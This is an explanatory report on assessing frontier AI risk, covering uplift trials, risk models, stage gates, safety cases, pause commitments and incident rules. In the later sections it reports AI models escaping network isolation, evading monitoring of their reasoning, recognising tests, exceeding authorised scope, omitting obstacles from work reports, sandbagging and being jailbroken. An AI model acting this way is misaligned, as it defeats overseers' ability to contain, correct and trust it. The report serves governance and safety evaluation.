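For each attack, the team first estimated the economic damage it would cause each year if criminals made little or no use of AI, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then estimated how access to an AI model of a given ability would change four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They measured ability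 by scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

No data set connects a Cybench score with next year's ransomware losses, so the team relied on judgment. For one of the nine attacks, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates with a range around each, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and they varied more as the test tasks became harder.

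The team put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those leading into it. In the water-company example, the model's test score would affect the chance of reaching the pumps, which would affect the chance of a shutdown. A computer then picks a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

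The spread can be very wide because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose experts think that between 5 and 20 groups a year will attack the water company, and that a group inside the office network has a 0.5% to 3% chance of reaching the pumps. If the chances for the other steps stay at 20% and 50%, the yearly chance of a shutdown is about 0.25% using both low estimates and about 6% using both high ones.

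Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for a system that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Of the 14 kinds of step in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

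The evidence for these results is thin. For the scenarios that the nine specialists did not cover, the team used language models to stand in for experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The models' estimates of total risk were lower than people's and had less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method also can't distinguish between AI systems that complete every task in a test, even if one is more capable, because they get the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

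### What happened when novices had AI help

Researchers can replace some of this guesswork by running a human uplift study as a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

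Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily explain this difference. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

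After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduced chance of success and one more than doubled. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers expressed some confidence that AI had not had a large effect.

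Researchers have found a similar pattern in hacking. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most estimates for whole attacks were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI also had requests refused by the models, which slowed them down.

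The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. In a risk model, such an effect could increase both the number of people who attempt an attack and their chance of success.

Both trials measured how well people did with help from 2025 models. In AISI's 2026 cyber tests, newer models completed long attacks without help, so a criminal with little skill might now be able to have a model carry out the whole attack. Laboratory work still has to be done by a person, so the biology trial is harder to dismiss as out of date.

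### Why AISI's laboratory findings look different

The UK AI Security Institute's own results, published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, seem more worrying at first sight. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. In the institute's internal studies, novices using a model could also succeed at hard practical tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

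The 4.7 figure is for writing instructions, while participants in the Hong trial had to carry out the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) also found a large effect on computer-based biology tasks, where novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

A ratio of odds above 1 is also larger than the ratio of probabilities, and the two are close only when success is rare. Suppose that 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds of success would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, so the AI group would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times.

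AISI reported the practical result without a success rate for people without a model, so a reader cannot tell how much of the success was due to AI. In the Hong trial, some novices with a model also succeeded, but slightly more succeeded without one.

The two teams disagree about whether people who use the models more are more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues could study this for only one task, because the others had too few successes, and found that heavier users did no better. AISI found a link, but heavier use might not have caused the success, since someone who is making progress has more to ask about.

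Researchers still disagree about why the novices in the Hong trial gained so little. One possible reason is a lack of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a lack of skill as often a bigger barrier for untrained people than a lack of knowledge. Both groups in the Hong trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

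Another possible reason is bad advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong, but that the accuracy of such advice had improved by 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people from causing harm.

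The estimate of 1.4 is probably already too low for current models if bad advice was the main obstacle, but it should stay accurate for longer if the main obstacle was manual skill. A new trial could help determine which it was, but these trials are slow. The earlier one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way, according to a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. That schedule would be too slow for a model with published weights, because its developer could not tighten the safeguards after a bad result.

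### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the uplift. Suppose people attempt a certain biological attack twice a year, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The baseline risk is then 2 in 10,000 a year. Also suppose a regulator allows a new model to add at most 1 in 10,000 a year.

If the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, the yearly risk rises to 2.8 in 10,000. This increase of 0.8 in 10,000 is within the limit. If the model multiplies the chance by 2.62, the increase is 3.24 in 10,000, which is well over the limit. Safeguards that prevent 80% of the added risk would reduce that increase to 0.65 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

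| Uplift for the whole attack | Added yearly risk, no safeguards | Added yearly risk, safeguards prevent 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.16 in 10,000 |
| 2.62 | 3.24 in 10,000 | 0.65 in 10,000 |
| 5.4 | 8.8 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |

Without safeguards, the model reaches the limit at an uplift of 1.5. This is close to the trial's central estimate and well inside its interval, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the model would be acceptable. If the true uplift were 2.62, the safeguards would have to prevent at least 69% of the added risk.

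The calculation also makes the doubtful assumption that Hong and colleagues' estimate of uplift for a typical task applies to a whole attack. If an attack had five independent steps and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing the attack by 1.4^5, or about 5.4. The model would then be over the limit even with the safeguards, as the last row of the table shows. If the model helped with only one of the five steps, the uplift for the attack would be 1.4. If one step remained impossible for novices, help with the other four would not increase their chance of completing the attack.

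The trial gives no clear sign that uplift builds up in this way. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, slightly less than for a typical task, but with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. The same multiplier also cannot apply to every step. If novices already complete a step 55% of the time, help cannot make them 2.62 times as likely to complete it.

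The number of attempts matters as much as their chance of success. If the model encouraged two more attempts a year and gave an uplift of 1.4, the yearly risk would be 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 in 10,000. The model would have added 3.6 in 10,000 of that risk, compared with 0.8 in 10,000 when only the chance of success changed.

To include severity, an assessor multiplies the probability by the harm. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average, an added risk of 0.8 in 10,000 a year equals 0.08 expected deaths a year, far fewer than many everyday products cause. A regulator may still reasonably be stricter about this risk than about the same number of deaths spread evenly, because the average combines a great many years with no deaths and a rare year with a thousand.

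The figure of 80% for safeguards would be hard to justify. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the effort required varies widely. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one system's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. Safeguards also tend to be stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds. Refusing 80% of dangerous requests would not necessarily prevent 80% of the added risk, because the attackers most likely to get past the safeguards may also be the most capable.

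### Added risk and total risk

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the risk the model adds. A regulator could instead limit absolute risk, the total from all sources. At an uplift of 1.4, the marginal risk is 0.8 in 10,000 and the absolute risk is 2.8 in 10,000.

Developers have a fair argument for using marginal risk. A company controls only its own model, and withholding it would not remove the original risk of 2 in 10,000. If a company had to keep the absolute risk below 1 in 10,000, it could not release even a model that gave attackers no help. But the people who might die in an attack face the absolute risk, whatever its source.

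Comparing each model only with the last one also hides the growth in total risk. If a developer releases five models in a row that each add 0.8 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, every model passes the test, but the risk rises from 2 to 6 in 10,000. That increase is four times what the regulator meant to allow.

Competition can have a similar effect. If five companies offer equally helpful models, each company's marginal risk is close to zero because an attacker could use one of the other four. Together, though, the five companies have raised the total risk.

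Researchers face the same choice of baseline when they decide what the control group in an uplift trial may use. Hong and colleagues blocked every known AI tool for their internet group, including AI summaries in search results, so they measured the effect of having AI compared with having none. If the control group had used the previous year's models, the trial would have measured only what the newer models added. That would help with a decision about one release, but a series of such trials could miss a large rise in risk over several years.

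A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Murray and colleagues compare every level of AI ability with the same starting point, in which attackers make almost no use of AI. A regulator could use marginal risk to judge individual releases and set a separate ceiling on the total increase in risk since a chosen year. A single company could not tell whether the total had passed the ceiling, because it does not know how much its rivals' models help attackers. A national institute that tests models from several companies would be better placed to do so, though it would need to update the estimate if society became better protected or more people tried to cause harm.

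### Is a rough number better than none?

An estimate such as 0.65 in 10,000 is open to the charge of false precision, because it looks like a measurement although most of the numbers behind it may be guesses. A company's board might question a claim that an attack is "unlikely" but accept a decimal without asking where it came from. Nobody can check such a low estimate by waiting, because at 2 in 10,000 a year an attack would succeed about once in 5,000 years.

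The Hong trial provides some evidence for this charge. In a related study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Many of the inputs to quantitative risk models come from similar judgments.

But people could see this mistake because the forecasters had given numbers. According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk. If the experts had predicted only that AI would help novices "meaningfully", they could have argued afterwards that they were right. Murray and colleagues defend publishing their own uncertain figures on similar grounds, arguing that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. A developer that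 releases a model without an estimate has still judged the risk low enough, but outsiders cannot examine how it reached that judgment.

This is a good argument for publishing numbers, but not for treating them as accurate. An assessor should give a range, explain where each input came from and check whether the decision would change within the range. In the worked example it does change, since the model without safeguards passes at an uplift of 1.4 and fails at 2.62. The developer could strengthen the safeguards until the model passes at both values, or pay for a larger trial. If the model had passed or failed across the whole range, the exact figure would hardly matter. Even a wide range leaves out the kinds of attack that nobody has modelled, so an assessor still needs a margin for them.

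## Deciding whether to train, use or release a model

After estimating a model's risk, a developer has to decide in turn whether to start or continue training, whether its own staff may use the model, whether selected customers may use it, and finally whether everyone may. Engineers call these decision points stage gates, because work stops at each one until somebody has reviewed the evidence and approved the next stage.

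### Four gates

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (practical use by the company's employees) and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Developers often release a model to a few customers first, which makes four decision points in all.

| Gate | What the model can newly do | What reviewers need to see |
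|---|---|---|
| Training | Learn new abilities and run code in a sealed environment | A forecast of its abilities, results of attempts to break out, and a working way to stop the run |
| Internal deployment | Reach the internet, the company's code and its messages | Capability tests, and evidence that it stays within its instructions when it could exceed them |
| Limited release | Work for chosen customers, sometimes with fewer restrictions | Results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and checks on the customers |
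| General release | Work for anyone, including people who mean harm | An estimate of residual risk, lessons from the limited release, and outside evaluations |

The evidence differs between gates because each gate relies on different protections. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. During internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. Containment then provides less protection, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and live monitoring.

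A developer can reverse most of these decisions by stopping a training run or cutting off a customer, but it can't recall weights it has published. Before publishing them, it needs evidence of safety that would still hold if users removed every safeguard.

### Who signs

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group reads a Capabilities Report, on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, on how well the protections work. It then judges the residual risk, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The November 2026 post is looser and says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August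 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It still used the framework's thresholds for its autumn releases.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies at the time, describes similar arrangements at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's internal councils approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company.

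Governments have mostly left the final decision to companies. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also recommend that a company start or resume these activities only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

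The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but doesn't approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published before the Bletchley Park summit, listed a slightly stronger practice, in which developers would inform the authorities when a model reached a risk threshold and again before deploying it. This would have given officials time to object but not the power to block the model.

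Even to give advice, an evaluator needs access to the model. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and in autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A developer that relies on a particular outside evaluator for a release decision therefore needs a plan in case the evaluation can't take place.

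### Building a safety case

In a safety case, a developer explains to reviewers in writing why its test results justify going ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer therefore has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before it can write the case.

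A safety case starts with a claim, which should name the model, the use and the limit. The evidence consists of test results, records and expert judgments. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. For example, if a model fails to carry out ten simulated attacks, those failures are evidence, and the argument has to include reasons to expect that real criminals using the model would fail too.

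A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, even with every safeguard turned off. In November 2024, AISI published a template for making such inability arguments about cyberattacks. These arguments don't depend on how well the safeguards work or who the customers are, so they can support publishing the weights.

A reviewer challenges an inability argument by looking for a single success that the developer missed. The reviewer can give the model more computation, better tools or a human partner, or fine-tune it on relevant material. The reviewer should also ask whether the model deliberately did badly. In 2025, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly accounts for missed successes by treating the model's best performance in one round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

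The other approach is to accept that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards keep the risk within the limit. A reviewer then tries to defeat each safeguard and, more importantly, checks whether they could all fail together. Three filters that each stop 90% of dangerous requests would let through one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if every request that got past one filter got past them all. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Safeguards built into the weights can also weaken. AISI found that filtering a biological model's training data was effective, but not necessarily durable if users trained the model further.

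### A short example

Take the invented water company again. Ten criminal groups a year try to shut down its supply, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and the regulator allows a new model to add one percentage point to the yearly risk. Testing shows that the model raises a group's chance of getting from the office network to the pumps from 1% to 10%. That is far above the 2% at which the model would reach the limit without safeguards, so an inability argument would fail. A safeguards case could look like this:

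- **Main claim:** offering the model to the public adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a shutdown.
- **Claim 1:** about ten groups will try each year. The evidence is police and intelligence records.
- **Claim 2:** a group with the model's full help gets from the office network to the pumps at most 10% of the time. The evidence is a study of moderately skilled people attacking a simulated plant.
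- **Claim 3:** the safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting that help. The evidence is a month of attempts by hired experts to get past them.
- **Argument:** a group with help succeeds 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. If one group has help and nine do not, the yearly chance of a shutdown is about 1.9%, compared with 1% without the model.

The increase is 0.9 percentage points, so the model passes. A reviewer would concentrate on claim 3:

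| Groups that get the model's help | Yearly chance of a shutdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | None |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
| 2 in 10 | 2.8% | 1.8 points |
| All 10 | 9.6% | 8.6 points |

One more group is enough to exceed the limit. The last row shows what could happen if a criminal found a universal jailbreak and sold it to the others. A month of separate attempts by hired experts provides little evidence of how likely that is. The developer could respond by restricting help with industrial equipment to verified customers, or by showing that it would detect and block a new jailbreak within days. It should also list events that would invalidate the case, such as a published jailbreak or a rise in the number of groups.

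### When the model is the suspected attacker

A developer also needs a safety case for the possibility that a model works against its instructions without any criminal involved. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards, a step it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces them in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

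- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A model that hid its intentions well could appear to satisfy Apollo's second and third claims, so the case depends heavily on detection. Evidence that detection works weakened during 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. He accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

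### The EU procedure

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these ideas into a procedure. In outline, a signatory goes through the following steps:

1. It writes a safety and security framework that defines its risk tiers, its safeguards and the points during development at which it will check the model.
2. It identifies and analyses the risks, using outside information, tests of the model and risk models, and estimates how probable and severe each harm is.
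3. It decides whether each risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the model's present level, and the developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and changes in the model. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
4. It has qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that has searched for evaluators and found none.
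5. It sends the EU AI Office a model report with its results and its reasons for going ahead, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

In a case like the water company's, the safeguards have to stop about 89% of the groups to keep the risk just within the limit, and about 94% if the developer wants a margin of half the limit. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so two developers with the same results could reach different decisions and both follow the Code.

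OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its framework under the Code and the framework that California's SB 53 requires. It defines three tiers for cyberattacks. In the lowest tier, a model helps about as much as public resources do, or assists with known methods. In the middle tier, it lets small organisations automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack, without human intervention. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021.

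OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a capability threshold, as a safety margin, because it could not rule this out. This protects against underestimating the model, but it doesn't tell outsiders how much residual risk the company would accept. OpenAI's framework has no numerical limit and leaves decisions on thresholds to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The British government's 2023 document set a stricter goal, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model had met a threshold. It also acknowledged that no fixed set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, which is a fair reason to leave some room for judgment. A company could still publish its reasons for each judgment in enough detail for others to disagree.

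Two parts of the framework look unfinished. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and says that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The description of the top cyber tier is also very close to the threshold that GPT-6 Astra met in September 2026. If OpenAI places Astra in that tier, it will need to add a fourth, because the Code requires a tier that has not yet been reached.

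### The promise to stop, in practice

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their threshold. The first company policies already took a similar approach. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of them and found that all set conditions for halting development and deployment.

Anthropic weakened its version of the promise in 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

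Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards. On 1 September, it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

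Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level requires more safeguards, but the company doesn't have to stop. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, the company must also reduce the risks of developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, so in effect the company released the model generally but restricted access to its most dangerous ability.

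On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

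A framework based only on capability thresholds would not explain these two release decisions. Astra went on sale with restrictions even though it had crossed the highest threshold for cyberattacks, while GPT-6.1 Astra was held back, reportedly because of its behaviour.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also classed as Critical for cybersecurity. It was the company's first external release at the High level for AI self-improvement, a category for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often failed to mention known obstacles in reports on its work. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model had reached the High level, but he doesn't expect its added monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when they matter most. He also considers the similar alignment scores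 a bad sign, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

### Does pausing alone help?

The usual defence of conditional promises is that if a company stops alone, its rivals will overtake it and build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, while it loses revenue and influence it could have used to improve safety. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind.

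This argument is strongest for a long pause over an ability that rivals are about to offer to everyone. It is weaker for short pauses, because AISI has found that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so an 11-day halt is unlikely to change who leads for long. The argument also doesn't apply well to accidents in a company's own systems. If a model might escape from OpenAI's training environment, OpenAI removes that particular danger by stopping, whatever its rivals do.

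Conditional promises also have a logical weakness. At most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer promised to pause only when it had one, the promise would bind one company at most. In a close race it would bind none, and that is when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. Outsiders also have little reason to rely on a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep.

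A rule for all leading developers would avoid much of this problem, and the companies moved towards asking for one. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of shared capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

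It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. At best, perplexity could support a shared threshold alongside tests that others can repeat.

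Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. If slowing down became necessary, they would set thresholds for the automation of AI research. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work on safety or on spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company would lose less than it would from a complete stop, so it might be more willing to comply, but somebody would have to check that it had moved the resources.

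### Risks that appear before release

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the emerging challenges for developers and the technical practices they most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. Incidents that required neither a public release nor a malicious customer had already given the institute reason to focus on development. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, and AISI had disclosed unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cyber tests.

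As early as 2023, the British government warned that a high-risk system could cause harm before release if it leaked, was stolen or something went wrong during internal deployment. AISI's 2024 definition of a safety case also covered training. But most duties are still tied to release. The Seoul commitments require an assessment before deployment in every case, but during training only "as appropriate". The EU model report is due when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

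If a model can cause harm during training, a full assessment at the end of training comes too late. Developers first have to decide whether to start the run, before there is a finished model to test, so they rely on forecasts, tests of earlier versions and evidence that the containment works. During the run, they can test saved versions of the model. Evaluations also need approval, since testers often switch off safeguards and give the model tools for carrying out attacks. The US agencies therefore list evaluations alongside training runs and deployments, and advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws in them.

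OpenAI proposed a gate of this kind in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations. Developers should:

- avoid rewarding models for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the training environment;
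- track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it;
- store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
- monitor the run live, with a system that can alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

These guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can soon make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That is a good reason to expect gaps in a safety case for training, and a reason to demand wider safety margins before a run starts.

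A review before training isn't enough, because a model's abilities and behaviour change during the run. A board can spend weeks deciding whether to release a model, but an agent that has found a way onto the internet may do damage within minutes. OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to IT之家. A person or a monitor still has to trigger the halt, so the company's leaders need to decide before the run which warning signs will stop it and which employees may act without asking them.

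## Reporting incidents and revising the assessment

A developer approves a model based on evidence about one version, with particular tools and safeguards, at one time. If any of these changes, the approval may no longer be justified, even if the original assessment was sound. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring the model after approving it. The developer also needs to learn about accidents elsewhere, and depends on other organisations to report them.

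### Why an assessment expires

Further training can give a model new abilities, and new tools can make its existing abilities more dangerous. A model that can explain industrial controls poses a different risk once a customer connects it to a working pumping station. Users also put models to uses that the developer never tested. Safeguards tend to weaken because attackers keep trying to get past them, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. Outside conditions can also change the risk, for instance if more criminal groups start to attack water companies.

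Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must update their model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include the following:

- more training, new tools or extra computation have materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near-miss has involved the model or a similar one;
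- new findings have undermined the earlier tests.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion. A large developer must publish its own criteria for updating its safety framework and for deciding when it has substantially modified a model.

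After releasing a model, the developer should monitor attempts to defeat its safeguards, new kinds of use, and reports from customers and researchers. Agents need closer monitoring because they can act faster than people can review their work. Japan AISI, the country's national institute, assumes in its guidance that incidents are inevitable, so organisations must be able to see what a system is doing and contain it.

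Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary security monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several online services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently each time.

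### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices concerning incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The ten practices build on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, which a recent executive order requires US agencies to use.

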